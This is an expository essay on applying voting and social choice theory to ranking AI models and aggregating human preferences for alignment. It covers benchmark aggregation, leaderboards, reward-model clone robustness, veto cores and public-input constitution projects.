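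A suite can also measure several things on each test, such as accuracy, speed and length of output. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats each measure as a voter. On a logic test in HELM, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length, so the majority votes formed a Condorcet cycle. A search through sets of three measures found cycles on 51 of 57 subjects. Ordering the models by average rank removes the cycles, but then adding a model could reverse the order of two others on 44 subjects.

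They also looked for conditions under which majority comparison works. One is single-peakedness, which means the models can be arranged along a line so that each measure ranks one model first and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Majorities then can't form a cycle. This condition held for every subject in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they checked, or 41 per cent. A benchmark's designers can test for single-peakedness before choosing a rule.

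Mean win rate is harder for developers to rig by training on the tests than average scores or pairwise majority. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tests a developer would have to train on to put a given model first, assuming that training makes the model the best on those tests and changes nothing else. In a suite of 24 tests and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tests under mean win rate, 13 under average scores and 12 under pairwise majority. Majority takes so few because a model that comes first on half the tests at least ties with every rival. If that model came last on the other half, its mean win rate would be only about 0.5, far below that of a consistently good model.

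### What voting rules add to Elo ratings

Elo ratings, which come from chess, are another common way to rank AI systems. They use the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, where a lead of 400 points means winning about 91 per cent of the time. An evaluator can apply them to tests by counting a win each time one model outscores another.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* proposes ranking AI systems with voting rules, treating each test as a voter. Evaluators then don't have to put scores from different tests on a common scale, and can choose a rule for its known properties. One is population consistency: if the same system wins on two separate sets of tests, it also wins when the sets are combined. No rule that always gives a definite winner can guarantee this and also always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one. Maximal lotteries can do both because they can divide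 the probability of winning among several systems, which is one reason the paper favours them.

The choice of voting rule made little difference to which system came first in the paper's own tests. The paper compared eight game-playing programs on 54 Atari games, and no two games ranked them in the same order. Still, all nine voting rules put the same program, the Condorcet winner, first, and only one program's relative position depended on the rule. GPT-4 also came first under every rule in a comparison of 25 language models from 2023. Nash averaging, a rival method that treats evaluation as a game against an opponent who picks the tests, put all its weight on four of the Atari games and produced a four-way tie.

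Elo can rank another model above a Condorcet winner. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, illustrate this with what is, apart from the letters, our five-voter example. Elo puts B first because B has the higher win rate. Their alternative, Soft Condorcet Optimization (SCO), chooses ratings θ that minimise

$$\sum_{a,b} N(a,b)\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta_b-\theta_a}{\tau}\right)$$

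where N(a, b) is the number of tests that rank a above b, σ is the logistic function and τ controls how sharply it rises. Each comparison adds almost 0 if the ratings clearly agree with it and almost 1 if they clearly contradict it. The sum is therefore roughly the number of comparisons that the ratings get wrong, which is what Kemeny's rule minimises exactly. In Elo's loss, the penalty for a contradicted comparison keeps growing as the gap between the ratings widens, so B's 5–0 win over C has more influence than it does in SCO.

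SCO always gives a Condorcet winner c the highest permitted rating, if the optimisation finds the true minimum. The comparisons between c and any rival b add up to

$$N(b,c) + \big[N(c,b)-N(b,c)\big]\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta_b-\theta_c}{\tau}\right)$$

The bracket is positive because c beats b on most tests, and raising c's rating lowers the last factor. This is true for every rival b, so the sum keeps falling until c's rating reaches the maximum.

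Computers can find Kemeny's ranking by checking every order only if the list is short. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) ranked 16 candidates, which have about 21 trillion possible orders, so it used SCO instead, with up to 360 games as voters. SCO's usual search method can settle on ratings that aren't the best. In Lanctot and colleagues' tests on real elections and competitions, when there was a Condorcet winner, SCO ranked it first in 92 to 100 per cent of cases with up to 500 alternatives, but in only 56 per cent of cases with more.

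SCO is most useful when many comparisons are missing. In simulated tournaments among 20 players, it came closer to the true ranking than the other methods when at least 59 per cent of the pairs had never met. The largest test used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, played by 52,958 people. Each game has 21 pairs of players, so guessing would get 10.5 wrong on average. On games held out from the fitting, Elo and Copeland both got 8.34 pairs wrong per game, and SCO got 8.10. This gain is small, and 8.10 was the lowest point on a curve that later rose. The error might have been higher if the stopping point had been chosen without seeing the held-out games. A variant of SCO that doesn't always put Condorcet winners first did slightly better, at 8.05, so respecting majorities probably doesn't explain the improvement.

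### Leaderboards where people vote

On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site fits a single Bradley–Terry model to everyone's votes. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Hacking* that such rankings are implicitly Borda counts.

The earlier derivation for reward models applies here with one adjustment. It assumed that every response faces the same mix of opponents, but LMArena shows some pairs of models more often than others. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes a fit that divides each vote's weight by how often the site shows that pair, so every pair counts equally. With enough votes, the leaderboard then ranks models by their average share of votes against all the others. Whether one model ranks above another therefore depends on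 which other models are on the site.

A leaderboard's ranking also depends on what its users want from the models. Suppose 60 per cent of users mostly want code and rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, while 40 per cent mostly want fiction and rank them in reverse. The leaderboard puts the models in the coders' order, so a fiction user who tries the top three sees only the three they like least. Haghtalab and colleagues give a second population in which 60 per cent of users still prefer the earlier letter in every pair, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c and nobody ranks f higher than fourth. The top three serve these users well. A Bradley–Terry fit gives both populations the same ranking, however many votes it uses.

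They propose a standard called local stability, which applies the idea behind justified representation to leaderboards. For every k, no more than 1/k of users should prefer any given lower-ranked model to all of the top k. The first population breaks this rule at k = 3, because 40 per cent of users prefer f to all of the top three. Their algorithm fills the list in rounds, each time adding models for users whom the earlier choices served poorly. Choosing a top k requires each user to make a number of comparisons roughly proportional to k.

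The proven guarantee is much weaker than the standard. For complete rankings, it allows about 64/k of users to prefer an outside model, so it rules out nothing until k exceeds 64. The algorithms did better in a simulation with 20 models, where they met the standard every time. Haghtalab and colleagues fitted a ranking to LMArena's votes in each of the 20 largest prompt categories, then generated users whose preferences varied around these rankings. The Bradley–Terry order violated the standard for the top four and top five when users stayed close to their category's ranking, for the top five when they varied more, and not at all when they varied most.

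So the single ranking wasn't far wrong for these simulated users, each of whom had one fixed ranking of models. Someone who asks for both code and poems might need two rankings. Separate leaderboards for different kinds of prompt would help such users, and other researchers have built a system that ranks models for each prompt. The new algorithms also have to choose which models each user compares, so they can't be run on votes a site has already collected.

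Rankings are also subject to ordinary sampling error. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing a few votes can change which models rank highest. According to *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026), close ranks on leaderboards for AI agents often don't establish which of two systems is better. LMArena shows models as tied when their margins of error overlap, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that the better model is then hard to identify. More votes would narrow those margins, but we still couldn't tell from them which of Haghtalab and colleagues' two populations had voted.

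### Choosing a smaller set of tests

Running a full suite is expensive. BIG-bench has more than 200 tests, so it also has a "lite" version with 24. Such a subset is a sample of the voters, and *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) defines two ways it can represent the full suite.

Positional representation requires the chosen tests to reflect how often each model ranks highly in the full suite. The designer picks a group size g. For every rank r and whole number ℓ, a model that is among the top r on at least ℓ × g tests in the full suite must be among the top r on at least ℓ of the chosen tests. With 100 tests and g = 10, a model that comes first on 23 tests must come first on at least two of the chosen ones. If it is in the top two on 76, it must be in the top two on at least seven of the chosen ones.

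With n tests, the subset needs at least n/g tests, rounded down, and sometimes more. Suppose there are four tests, g = 2, and for every pair of tests some model ranks highly on only those two. Any two tests we choose will miss the model that ranks highly only on the other two, so we need three.

Procaccia and colleagues' greedy algorithm finds a suitable subset:

1. Go through all the first places, then all the second places, and so on. Whenever a model has appeared g more times, group those g appearances into a batch.
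2. Choose the test that contains appearances from the most batches.
3. Cross off those batches, choose the test that covers the most of the remaining ones, and repeat until none are left.

When g = 10, a model that is in the top r on 23 tests has two complete batches there. A model appears only once in each ranking, so the two batches come from different tests, and covering both takes two tests that rank the model in the top r.

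The algorithm selects at most on the order of (n/g) log m tests for m models. There are at most mn/g batches, and each appears in g of the n tests, so some test always covers at least a fraction g/n of the remaining batches. After about (n/g) ln m choices, at most n/g batches remain, and each further choice removes at least one. For 100 tests, 50 models and g = 10, the limit is about 49 tests, while the minimum is 10. In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on the limit by more than a logarithmic factor.

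Positional representation doesn't prevent overrepresentation. A model in the top ten on only 10 of 100 tests could be in the top ten on every test in the subset. Positional proportionality rules this out by requiring, for every model and every r, that the share of chosen tests ranking the model in the top r be within ε of the share in the full suite. If a model comes first on 20 of 100 tests and ε is 0.04, it must come first on 16 to 24 per cent of the chosen tests.

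A subset of ln(2m)/ε² tests can always achieve this, regardless of how many tests the full suite has. The proof draws that many tests at random. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of missing by more than ε for a given model and r is at most 1/(2m²). There are m² combinations, so by the union bound the whole draw succeeds at least half the time. In the worst case, on the order of (log m)/ε² tests are necessary. With 120 models, ln(2m)/ε² is 548 tests for ε = 0.1 and 137 for ε = 0.2, which is a lot for existing suites.

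Positional proportionality also preserves the result of every scoring rule to within ε. Suppose a rule gives s₁ = 1 point for first place, fewer for each lower place, and sₘ = 0 for last. A model's average score is then

$$\sum_{r=1}^{m-1} (s_r - s_{r+1}) \times (\text{share of tests that rank it in the top } r)$$

The differences between successive points are never negative and add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average of the shares. If every share is within ε of its true value, so is the score. Two models whose scores differ by more than 2ε on the full suite therefore keep their order.

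This doesn't extend to majority rules. Suppose a suite has six tests, one for each possible ranking of three models, so every pair of models ties. The three tests that rank the models ABC, BCA and CAB put each model in each place equally often, just as the full suite does. This subset is perfectly proportional, but its majorities form a cycle, with two of the three tests ranking A above B, two ranking B above C, and two ranking C above A.

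Procaccia and colleagues compared their methods with three subsets already in use, one of which ranks hospitals in California on patient safety.

| Full set | Tests or measures | Ranked | Existing subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench | 141 | 120 language models | 24 |
| HELM | 34 | 67 language models | 7 |
| Cal Hospital Compare | 50 | 282 hospitals | 12 |

In all three cases, the greedy algorithm found a subset that was smaller than the existing one and guaranteed representation to smaller groups of tests. For proportionality, integer programming, which is slower but finds the smallest possible subset, again produced smaller subsets with a lower ε. Organisations can also add to a subset that experts have chosen. Adding fewer than five measures to the hospital subset greatly reduced its ε.

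This comparison favours the new methods because it evaluates the subsets on properties that the algorithms optimise but the original designers may not have considered. It also uses the same models to choose and evaluate the subsets.

A subset chosen on past models may misrank new ones. If two tests have ranked every past model in the same order, the algorithm may drop one, but a new model might do well on the test it keeps and badly on the one it drops. A random subset is safer for new models because Hoeffding's inequality applies equally to models that didn't exist when the tests were drawn. A smaller subset chosen to fit past models has no such guarantee. Procaccia and colleagues expect their subsets to work reasonably well in the short term and recommend choosing them again from time to time, but they didn't test this on later models.

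A representative subset also inherits any bias in the full suite. If 60 of 100 tests are about coding, a subset that represents them will be mostly about coding too. Procaccia and colleagues let designers name groups of tests, such as all those in Chinese, and they guarantee each named group one place in the subset for every g tests it has in the full suite. But a language with fewer than g tests may still end up with none.

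## Should near-identical options count more than once?

A benchmark with 60 coding tests gives coding 60 votes. Similarly, when a language model writes the options, it may give one answer in dozens of wordings and another only once, and most of the methods described so far count every wording separately.

Suppose 40 per cent of people prefer response a to response b, 70 per cent prefer a to a third response, c, and 60 per cent prefer b to c. The average win rate is 60 per cent for b and 55 per cent for a, so b leads. Now suppose the model produces two more versions of c that differ from it only in an adjective or two. b still wins 60 per cent on average against a and the three versions of c. But a now wins (40 + 3 × 70)/4 = 62.5 per cent and takes the lead, although nobody's opinion of a or b has changed. A Bradley–Terry reward model would also switch from b to a, because it ranks responses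 by their average win rates.

### Discounting the copies

One view is that the number of copies should not matter. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model's output concentrates on a few answers, each with many possible paraphrases. The number of versions of an answer that annotators see depends on sampling and filtering as much as on what people want.

Voting theory has a requirement for this, independence of clones, which Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987 and the Schulze rule satisfies. Candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. Sampled texts rarely meet this definition exactly. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, therefore define robustness to approximate clones. They represent each response as a point in a space, for instance by its embedding. A method is robust if, for any set of responses and any tolerance δ, there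 is a distance ε such that adding a new response within ε of an existing one has only two small effects:

- The new response and its neighbour get rewards that differ by at most δ.
- No existing response's reward changes by more than δ.

This asks for more than Tideman's condition, since the whole reward function has to stay stable and not just the winner.

Standard reward fitting fails even when the copy is exact. In the proof, a beats b in 64 per cent of comparisons, b beats c in 64 per cent and c beats a in 55 per cent, so a has the highest average win rate. Adding one duplicate of c puts b first, because b beats c more often than a does. Developers can merge exact duplicates before training, but merging doesn't solve the problem of near-copies, because any similarity cut-off would treat two responses just inside it as one and two just outside it as entirely separate.

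Procaccia and colleagues give each response a weight instead. Imagine drawing points at random from the whole space and assigning each to the nearest sampled response. A response's weight w is the share of points it receives, so responses in a crowded region have to divide that region among them. The method then multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses and minimises

$$-\sum_{x,y} w(x)\,w(y)\,P(x \succ y)\,\log \sigma(r(x)-r(y)) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x w(x)\,r(x)^2$$

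where the last term stops the rewards from growing without limit. Setting the derivative to zero, as in the unweighted case, shows that the fit ranks responses by a weighted average win rate, the sum of w(y)P(x ≻ y) over all y.

They illustrate the weights with responses at three corners of a square, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), which get 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third response's weight drops to 0.025, and the copy gets 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, a little more than the original had alone, and the difference shrinks as the copy moves closer to the original.

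Their theorem says that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones under two conditions. Each person's reward must change gradually across the space, by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance. The data must also be representative, meaning that the recorded share for every pair equals the population's share. The proof turns the old fit into the new one in three steps:

1. Adjust the weights for the new response's arrival, which changes each of them by an amount of order ε.
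2. Split the original into two responses with identical win rates. This changes no rewards, because the two halves together carry the same weight as the whole.
3. Give the copy its true win rates, which also differ by an amount of order ε because people's rewards change gradually.

The rewards therefore change by an amount of order √ε. The constant in this bound grows as the smallest weight falls, and in a sample of 1,000 responses the smallest weight is at most 0.001. Such a sample also contains 499,500 pairs, far more than anyone would compare often enough for the data to be representative.

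### Descriptions of Paris

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on the request "Describe Paris". A language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and also simulated the annotators. Forty per cent of the annotators ranked the topics romance, art, food; 30 per cent ranked them food, romance, art; and 30 per cent art, food, romance. The researchers collected 1,000 comparisons, then built a second dataset of the same size with a fourth topic, restaurants, as a near-copy of food.

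Small neural networks trained on each dataset with the standard loss gave romance the highest average reward in the first dataset and art the highest in the second. With the weighted loss, the average rewards for the three topics stayed roughly the same.

We could have predicted the standard result from the annotators' stated tastes. If annotators always followed those tastes, and two descriptions on the same topic tied, romance would win 53 per cent of comparisons and art 50 per cent. With restaurants included, art would win 55 per cent and romance 50 per cent. Each description appeared in only one comparison, so the experiment did not meet the theorem's conditions, but it shows that the weights can still help. Procaccia and colleagues chose the population and the topics to expose the problem, and they draw no conclusion about how common it is. Ordinary descriptions of Paris would probably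 mix the topics.

### Space in place of copies

The weighted method needs a measure of similarity, and the result can depend on which one the developer chooses. In the opening example, if we count a comparison of a response with itself as a tie, a's weighted win rate minus b's is

$$0.1 \times \big(w(c) - w(a) - w(b)\big)$$

so a leads if c and its copies have more than half the total weight. In the unweighted fit this happens when they make up more than half the sample. In the weighted fit it happens when they are nearest to more than half the space, which a single copy of c could be if a and b lie close together. An odd response in an empty region can therefore count for more than a typical one.

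Distance in an embedding may also be a poor guide to what people care about. Two medical answers that differ only in whether the dose is 5 or 50 milligrams might be close together, although any patient would strongly prefer the correct one. Halpern and colleagues conclude that, with this method, the designer no longer has to find duplicates but has to decide when two responses count as close. The boundaries of the space also matter. In the Paris test, the space was a 1,500-dimensional cube, which may include many points that don't correspond to any reasonable answer. Procaccia and colleagues repeated the test with a space closer to the actual descriptions, and romance again came first in both datasets.

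### Frequency as the measure of a group's claim

Chooi and colleagues take the opposite view, that how often a model writes something can be a fair measure of how much power a group should have. Suppose a model writes a neutral summary 99 times in 100 and one that insults a minority the other time. All voters regard the neutral summaries as interchangeable, but 51 per cent slightly prefer the insult. The Schulze rule, which the Habermas machine uses, treats the 99 neutral summaries like a single candidate, and the insult wins by 51 to 49.

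The proportional veto core gives the opposite result. It lets a group block an option if the group's share of the people and the share of the output it prefers to that option add up to more than 100 per cent. The 49 per cent who object to the insult prefer the other 99 per cent of the output, so they can block the insult. The majority can't block the neutral summaries, because its shares are only 51 and 1 per cent.

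Merging the duplicates first would remove this protection. With one summary and one insult, each counting for half of the options, the objectors' total is 49 + 50 = 99 per cent, just too little to veto the insult. The majority's total is 51 + 50 = 101 per cent, so it can veto the summary, and the core contains only the insult.

But copies can change the veto core even when they seem irrelevant. In the opening example, 30 per cent of people prefer c to a. Suppose they all prefer b to a as well. With one copy of c, the options they prefer to a make up two-thirds of the list. Adding the group's 30 per cent share of people gives 97 per cent, which is too little for a veto. With three copies, those options make up four-fifths of the list and the total is 110 per cent, so the group can veto a, even though the same copies put a first by average win rate.

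Chooi and colleagues also object that independence of clones is fragile, because it applies only when every voter treats the options as clones. They cite an election from *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* in which the Schulze rule treats near-clones differently from exact ones. Halpern and colleagues find a similar weakness in maximal lotteries. Exact copies make no difference, but a near-copy can change the lottery however close it is. For example, if a and b tie exactly, the lottery may give b half the probability, but if a near-copy of a is added that ties with a and beats b by a single vote, b's probability falls to zero.

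### Why equal weight isn't neutral

Giving every option the same weight still means choosing a yardstick, the uniform distribution. Chooi and colleagues give an example where this goes wrong. The options are all the numbers from 0 to 1, and of 100 voters, 99 like only 0 and one likes only 1. A uniform random draw has no chance of producing either number, so a method that relies on sampling will choose something nobody likes. With ε below 0.01, the voter who likes 1 could also veto 0 by ranking it below all the other numbers they don't care about.

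The example is also relevant to the weighted reward fit. Procaccia and colleagues show that their loss approximates the loss from comparing every possible response with every other, using the nearest sampled response in place of each one. This gives every part of the response space equal weight, including parts containing only responses that nobody wants.

Chooi and colleagues suggest weighting options by how much people value them. If each person's utilities add up to 1, the distribution is

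$$\mu(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i(y)$$

In the example 0 now has a weight of 0.99 and 1 has a weight of 0.01, so the 99 voters can veto everything except 0. More generally, suppose a share x + ε of people rank every option in some set above every option outside it, and the set has more than a share 1 − x of total utility. Then only options in that set can be in the ε-PVC. (The published corollary for a single option requires a share x of the utility instead of 1 − x, which is enough only if x is at least one half.)

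This proposal requires knowing people's utilities, which comparisons don't reveal. It also doesn't settle how to treat copies. Someone who values a and c equally gives each a weight of one half, but if there are three copies of c and the utilities must still add up to 1, the three copies together get three quarters of the weight.

### Which responses people compare with each other

The frequency of each response is only part of the sampling problem, because it also matters which responses appear together. Take a population of three groups, with β = 5 in the Bradley–Terry model of each person's choices:

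| Response | Value to 30% | Value to another 30% | Value to the other 40% | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| y | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| z | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.51 |

People pick x over y 57 per cent of the time, y over z 57 per cent, and z over x 60 per cent. If the developer collects equal numbers of comparisons for all three pairs, z has the highest average win rate and gets the highest reward. If nearly all the comparisons are between x and y or between y and z, the fitted reward for y is about 0.3 below x's, and z's is about 0.3 below y's. z then comes last, although it has the highest average utility and people prefer it to x in a direct comparison.

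Gölz and colleagues found no upper limit to RLHF's distortion when some pairs are compared more often than others. NLHF keeps its guarantee because it uses the majority margin for each pair, however often that pair appears. Without a limit on how far the model can move, NLHF would mix x, y and z in this example and achieve an average utility of 0.42. Gölz and colleagues find the RLHF result worrying for Chatbot Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. The reweighting in the previous section corrects for uneven pairs, but a company that entered several near-identical models could still affect the order of its rivals.

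Adding copies of an option can have the same effect as sampling it more often. Gölz and colleagues note that in the earlier example, where c made up nearly all the sampled responses, a developer would get the same result by copying c many times and sampling the list evenly.

Keeping a model's own frequencies during training also has a practical advantage. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, RLHF's guarantee is strongest when the data match the reference model's output. The fit then concentrates on the responses the model is likely to produce. Weighting by regions of an embedding removes the effect of copies, but it could move the data away from that distribution and weaken the guarantee.

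### Who controls the generator

If frequency determines who can block what, whoever trains or prompts the model has power over the result. In the insult example, a minority of 10 per cent has a veto only if neutral summaries make up more than 90 per cent of the output. Changing the prompt so that the model writes the insult 10 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent would remove this veto, even if no voter's preferences changed. Under the weighted fit, whoever chooses the embedding and the boundaries of the space has similar power.

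Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a base model, which hasn't been trained on human feedback, because base models seem more politically moderate. GPT's default compromise on abortion did very badly with simulated conservatives, which is a reason for caution about tuned models. A company could also fine-tune a model to be neutral.

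They also suggest picking a random voter and having the model write from that person's point of view. Frequency then has a clear meaning, since a view held by 40 per cent of people should appear in about 40 per cent of the statements. However, this wouldn't protect the minority from the insult if everyone who prefers the insult would also write it. The majority would then have 51 per cent of the people and 51 per cent of the statements, enough to veto the neutral summary. In the original example, the minority was safe because the model rarely wrote insults.

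Researchers could test some of this disagreement by giving the same people the same decision with lists of options drawn from several models, or from one model with several prompts. If the relative ranking of the options common to all the lists kept changing, that would favour discounting copies. Finding many near-duplicates in real preference data would also favour it, as long as annotators rated them alike. If annotators often rated near-duplicates differently, the weights would be merging responses that people want to keep apart.

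The case for using frequency would be stronger if a model produced each view as often as it appears in surveys, and if people accepted the generator before they knew what it would write. Majority approval of the generator wouldn't be enough, because the veto exists to protect people whom the majority can outvote.

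## How well real samples meet the assumptions

Whoever chooses which people to ask has power over the result, but the theorems mostly take that choice as given. Brodkey and colleagues, for instance, assume that each respondent is drawn independently from the population that will use the model. Most of the guarantees also assume that people answer honestly, and methods that simulate voters need a model that predicts preferences correctly.

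### Paid annotators, users and the public

Developers using ordinary RLHF make little attempt to meet the first assumption, because they usually hire contractors as annotators. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if the contractors aren't representative, the trained model doesn't optimise society's preferences.

Collecting comparisons from a chatbot's own users brings the sample closer to the people the model serves, but leaves out everyone who doesn't use the chatbot. According to *Users as Annotators* (2025), the usual quality checks (contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers) aren't feasible with anonymous users. It proposes filtering and weighting their answers instead, using known differences in quality between models. Such a filter could also discard answers from attentive people with unusual tastes.

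The best-documented attempt to ask the public instead is a 2023 project by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 US adults helped to write a constitution for a language model. A survey company recruited them to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, but couldn't match it by race.

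The researchers also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They thought the filter would do little harm, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But by that figure, it could have excluded as many as two adults in five. In *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), Anthropic said it was seeking a "roughly representative" sample.

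The project used Polis, and participants could add their own statements after 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant. For example, they removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing.

The researchers chose among the 275 statements using a score called group-aware consensus. Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, and the score is the share of one group that agrees with a statement multiplied by the share of the other. If 90 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other agree, the score is 0.45. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. That put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement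 with 85 per cent support in both groups would have just missed it.

A minority can block a statement under this score, but its power doesn't depend on its size, as it does in the proportional veto core. If Polis put 50 people who vote alike in a group of their own, they could exclude a statement that everybody else supported.

Chance also affected which statements were selected. The participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 139 per statement if spread evenly. If the two groups were equally large and 85 per cent of each agreed with a statement, the score measured from 70 votes per group could easily have been anywhere from 0.62 to 0.82. The median statement scored 0.70, which means many statements were close enough to the cut-off that another sample of 1,002 people could have changed the list.

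### What the public's principles changed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two documents shared about half of their concepts. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour.

The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the improvement was comparatively large on disability. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer.

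On political questions, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative than the other model's of the opinions of every group of Americans, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. If so, following the public's principles about impartiality made the model resemble the public less. A developer has to decide whether a representative model should share people's opinions or behave as they want it to. The study didn't directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

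OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of whom lived in the United States. Participants had to read English but could write in their own language. Each person ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people's values differ, explained their choices, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer.

OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. OpenAI notes that the ranking model had earlier been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it applied the Spec. Some of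 the agreement could therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec.

Researchers and a reasoning model then turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short news report, says that the company updated its guidelines on political content. OpenAI deferred some proposals and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. The reviewers weighed risks that participants hadn't considered, such as mass manipulation. The participants never voted on the amendments, so the survey was only advisory.

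The published dataset contains 18,384 evaluations of 1,078 prompts by 1,012 people, or about 17 people per prompt, according to HyperAI's *CA‑1 Human Preference Alignment Dataset*. If a random 17 people split evenly on a question, the margin of error is about 24 percentage points, so the data can show broad patterns but little about any single prompt. Comparing countries on one prompt would be even less reliable, because typically only five or six of the 17 people would live in the US and the rest would be drawn from 18 other countries.

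In 2026 Anthropic surveyed a much larger sample. 新智元's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the company questioned 51,993 Americans, including people who never use AI, and weighted the answers to match the census by age, gender, education and race. This is much closer to the random sample the theorems assume. However, the questions it describes are about people's hopes and fears for AI and who should regulate it. Sixty-four per cent worried about losing jobs to AI, for example, but a developer can't infer from that how a chatbot should answer a prompt.

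### Models that answer for people

A model that could predict people's answers would make it possible to put every question to everyone. OpenAI's follow-up to its survey gives some idea of how well such predictions work. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, scored each response using the criteria that participants had written and rated. They then asked 982 people (685 from the original survey and 297 new) to rank new responses to 140 of the prompts.

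When two responses had different scores, people preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The result was similar for old and new participants. The task was hard because the responses were a popular answer and two rewritten versions of it. The score is also the same for everyone, so it can't match every person's preference when people disagree. If people split 65 to 35 on a pair, the best possible score predicts their preference correctly 65 per cent of the time.

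The scores were better at predicting the group's overall ranking, matching the order of about 75 per cent of pairs. Some individual differences cancel out in a group, which helps methods that need only vote shares, but not methods for finding a minority with a shared complaint, which require data on who objects to what.

Errors that favour one side don't cancel out, however many people a model simulates. Suppose 40 per cent of people support a policy. A model correctly identifies 90 per cent of the supporters but mistakes 30 per cent of the opponents for supporters. It is right about 78 per cent of people, yet it predicts support of

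$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.54$$

and reports a majority in favour. If p is the true share, q the share the model would predict for the whole population, and k the number of people simulated, the typical error is

$$\sqrt{(q-p)^2 + \frac{q(1-q)}{k}}$$

This comes to 14.9 percentage points for 100 simulated people and 14.0 for 10,000. It never falls below 14, because only the second term depends on k. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal the problem, since a model that was also right 78 per cent of the time but made mistakes equally often in both directions would predict 44 per cent and get the majority right.

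An error that raised support for every option equally wouldn't change which one came first. The danger is a model that is more accurate for some groups or options than others, as the experiment with simulated conservatives suggested. In the proportional veto core, for example, a group of 30 per cent can block a statement if its members all prefer more than 70 per cent of the alternatives to it. If the model counts only two-thirds of the group as objectors, that threshold rises to 80 per cent.

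In the Google DeepMind study *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked how people feel about being represented by a model. The 746 participants tried three ways of dividing an AI safety budget among four priorities. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single model interviewed them and wrote the budget on its own.

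Most people preferred to take part directly, but they preferred the agents to the single model. The agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. People were rating the process, and someone could be satisfied with an agent that had misunderstood them.

Anthis and colleagues cite mixed evidence on the agents' accuracy. In earlier research, agents predicted individuals' policy choices better than political orientation did. But another study found that agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the underlying model's default positions as they debated.

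Simulated people may also agree too easily. When Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 discussions in which agents representing invented personas drafted policies on swarms of AI agents, every discussion ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. The researchers switched the task to dividing a budget in order to produce disagreement. A voting method tested only on such agreeable personas will look better at finding consensus than it would with real people.

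### What an annotator can gain by lying

In the five-voter example, three annotators rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, so B has the highest fitted reward. If one of the three falsely reports A, C, B, then B wins 80 per cent of its comparisons with C instead of all of them, and its average win rate falls to 60 per cent, the same as A's. A developer who optimises strongly for reward would then get a model that answers A half the time instead of almost never. If a second of the three also reports A, C, B, A has the highest fitted reward.

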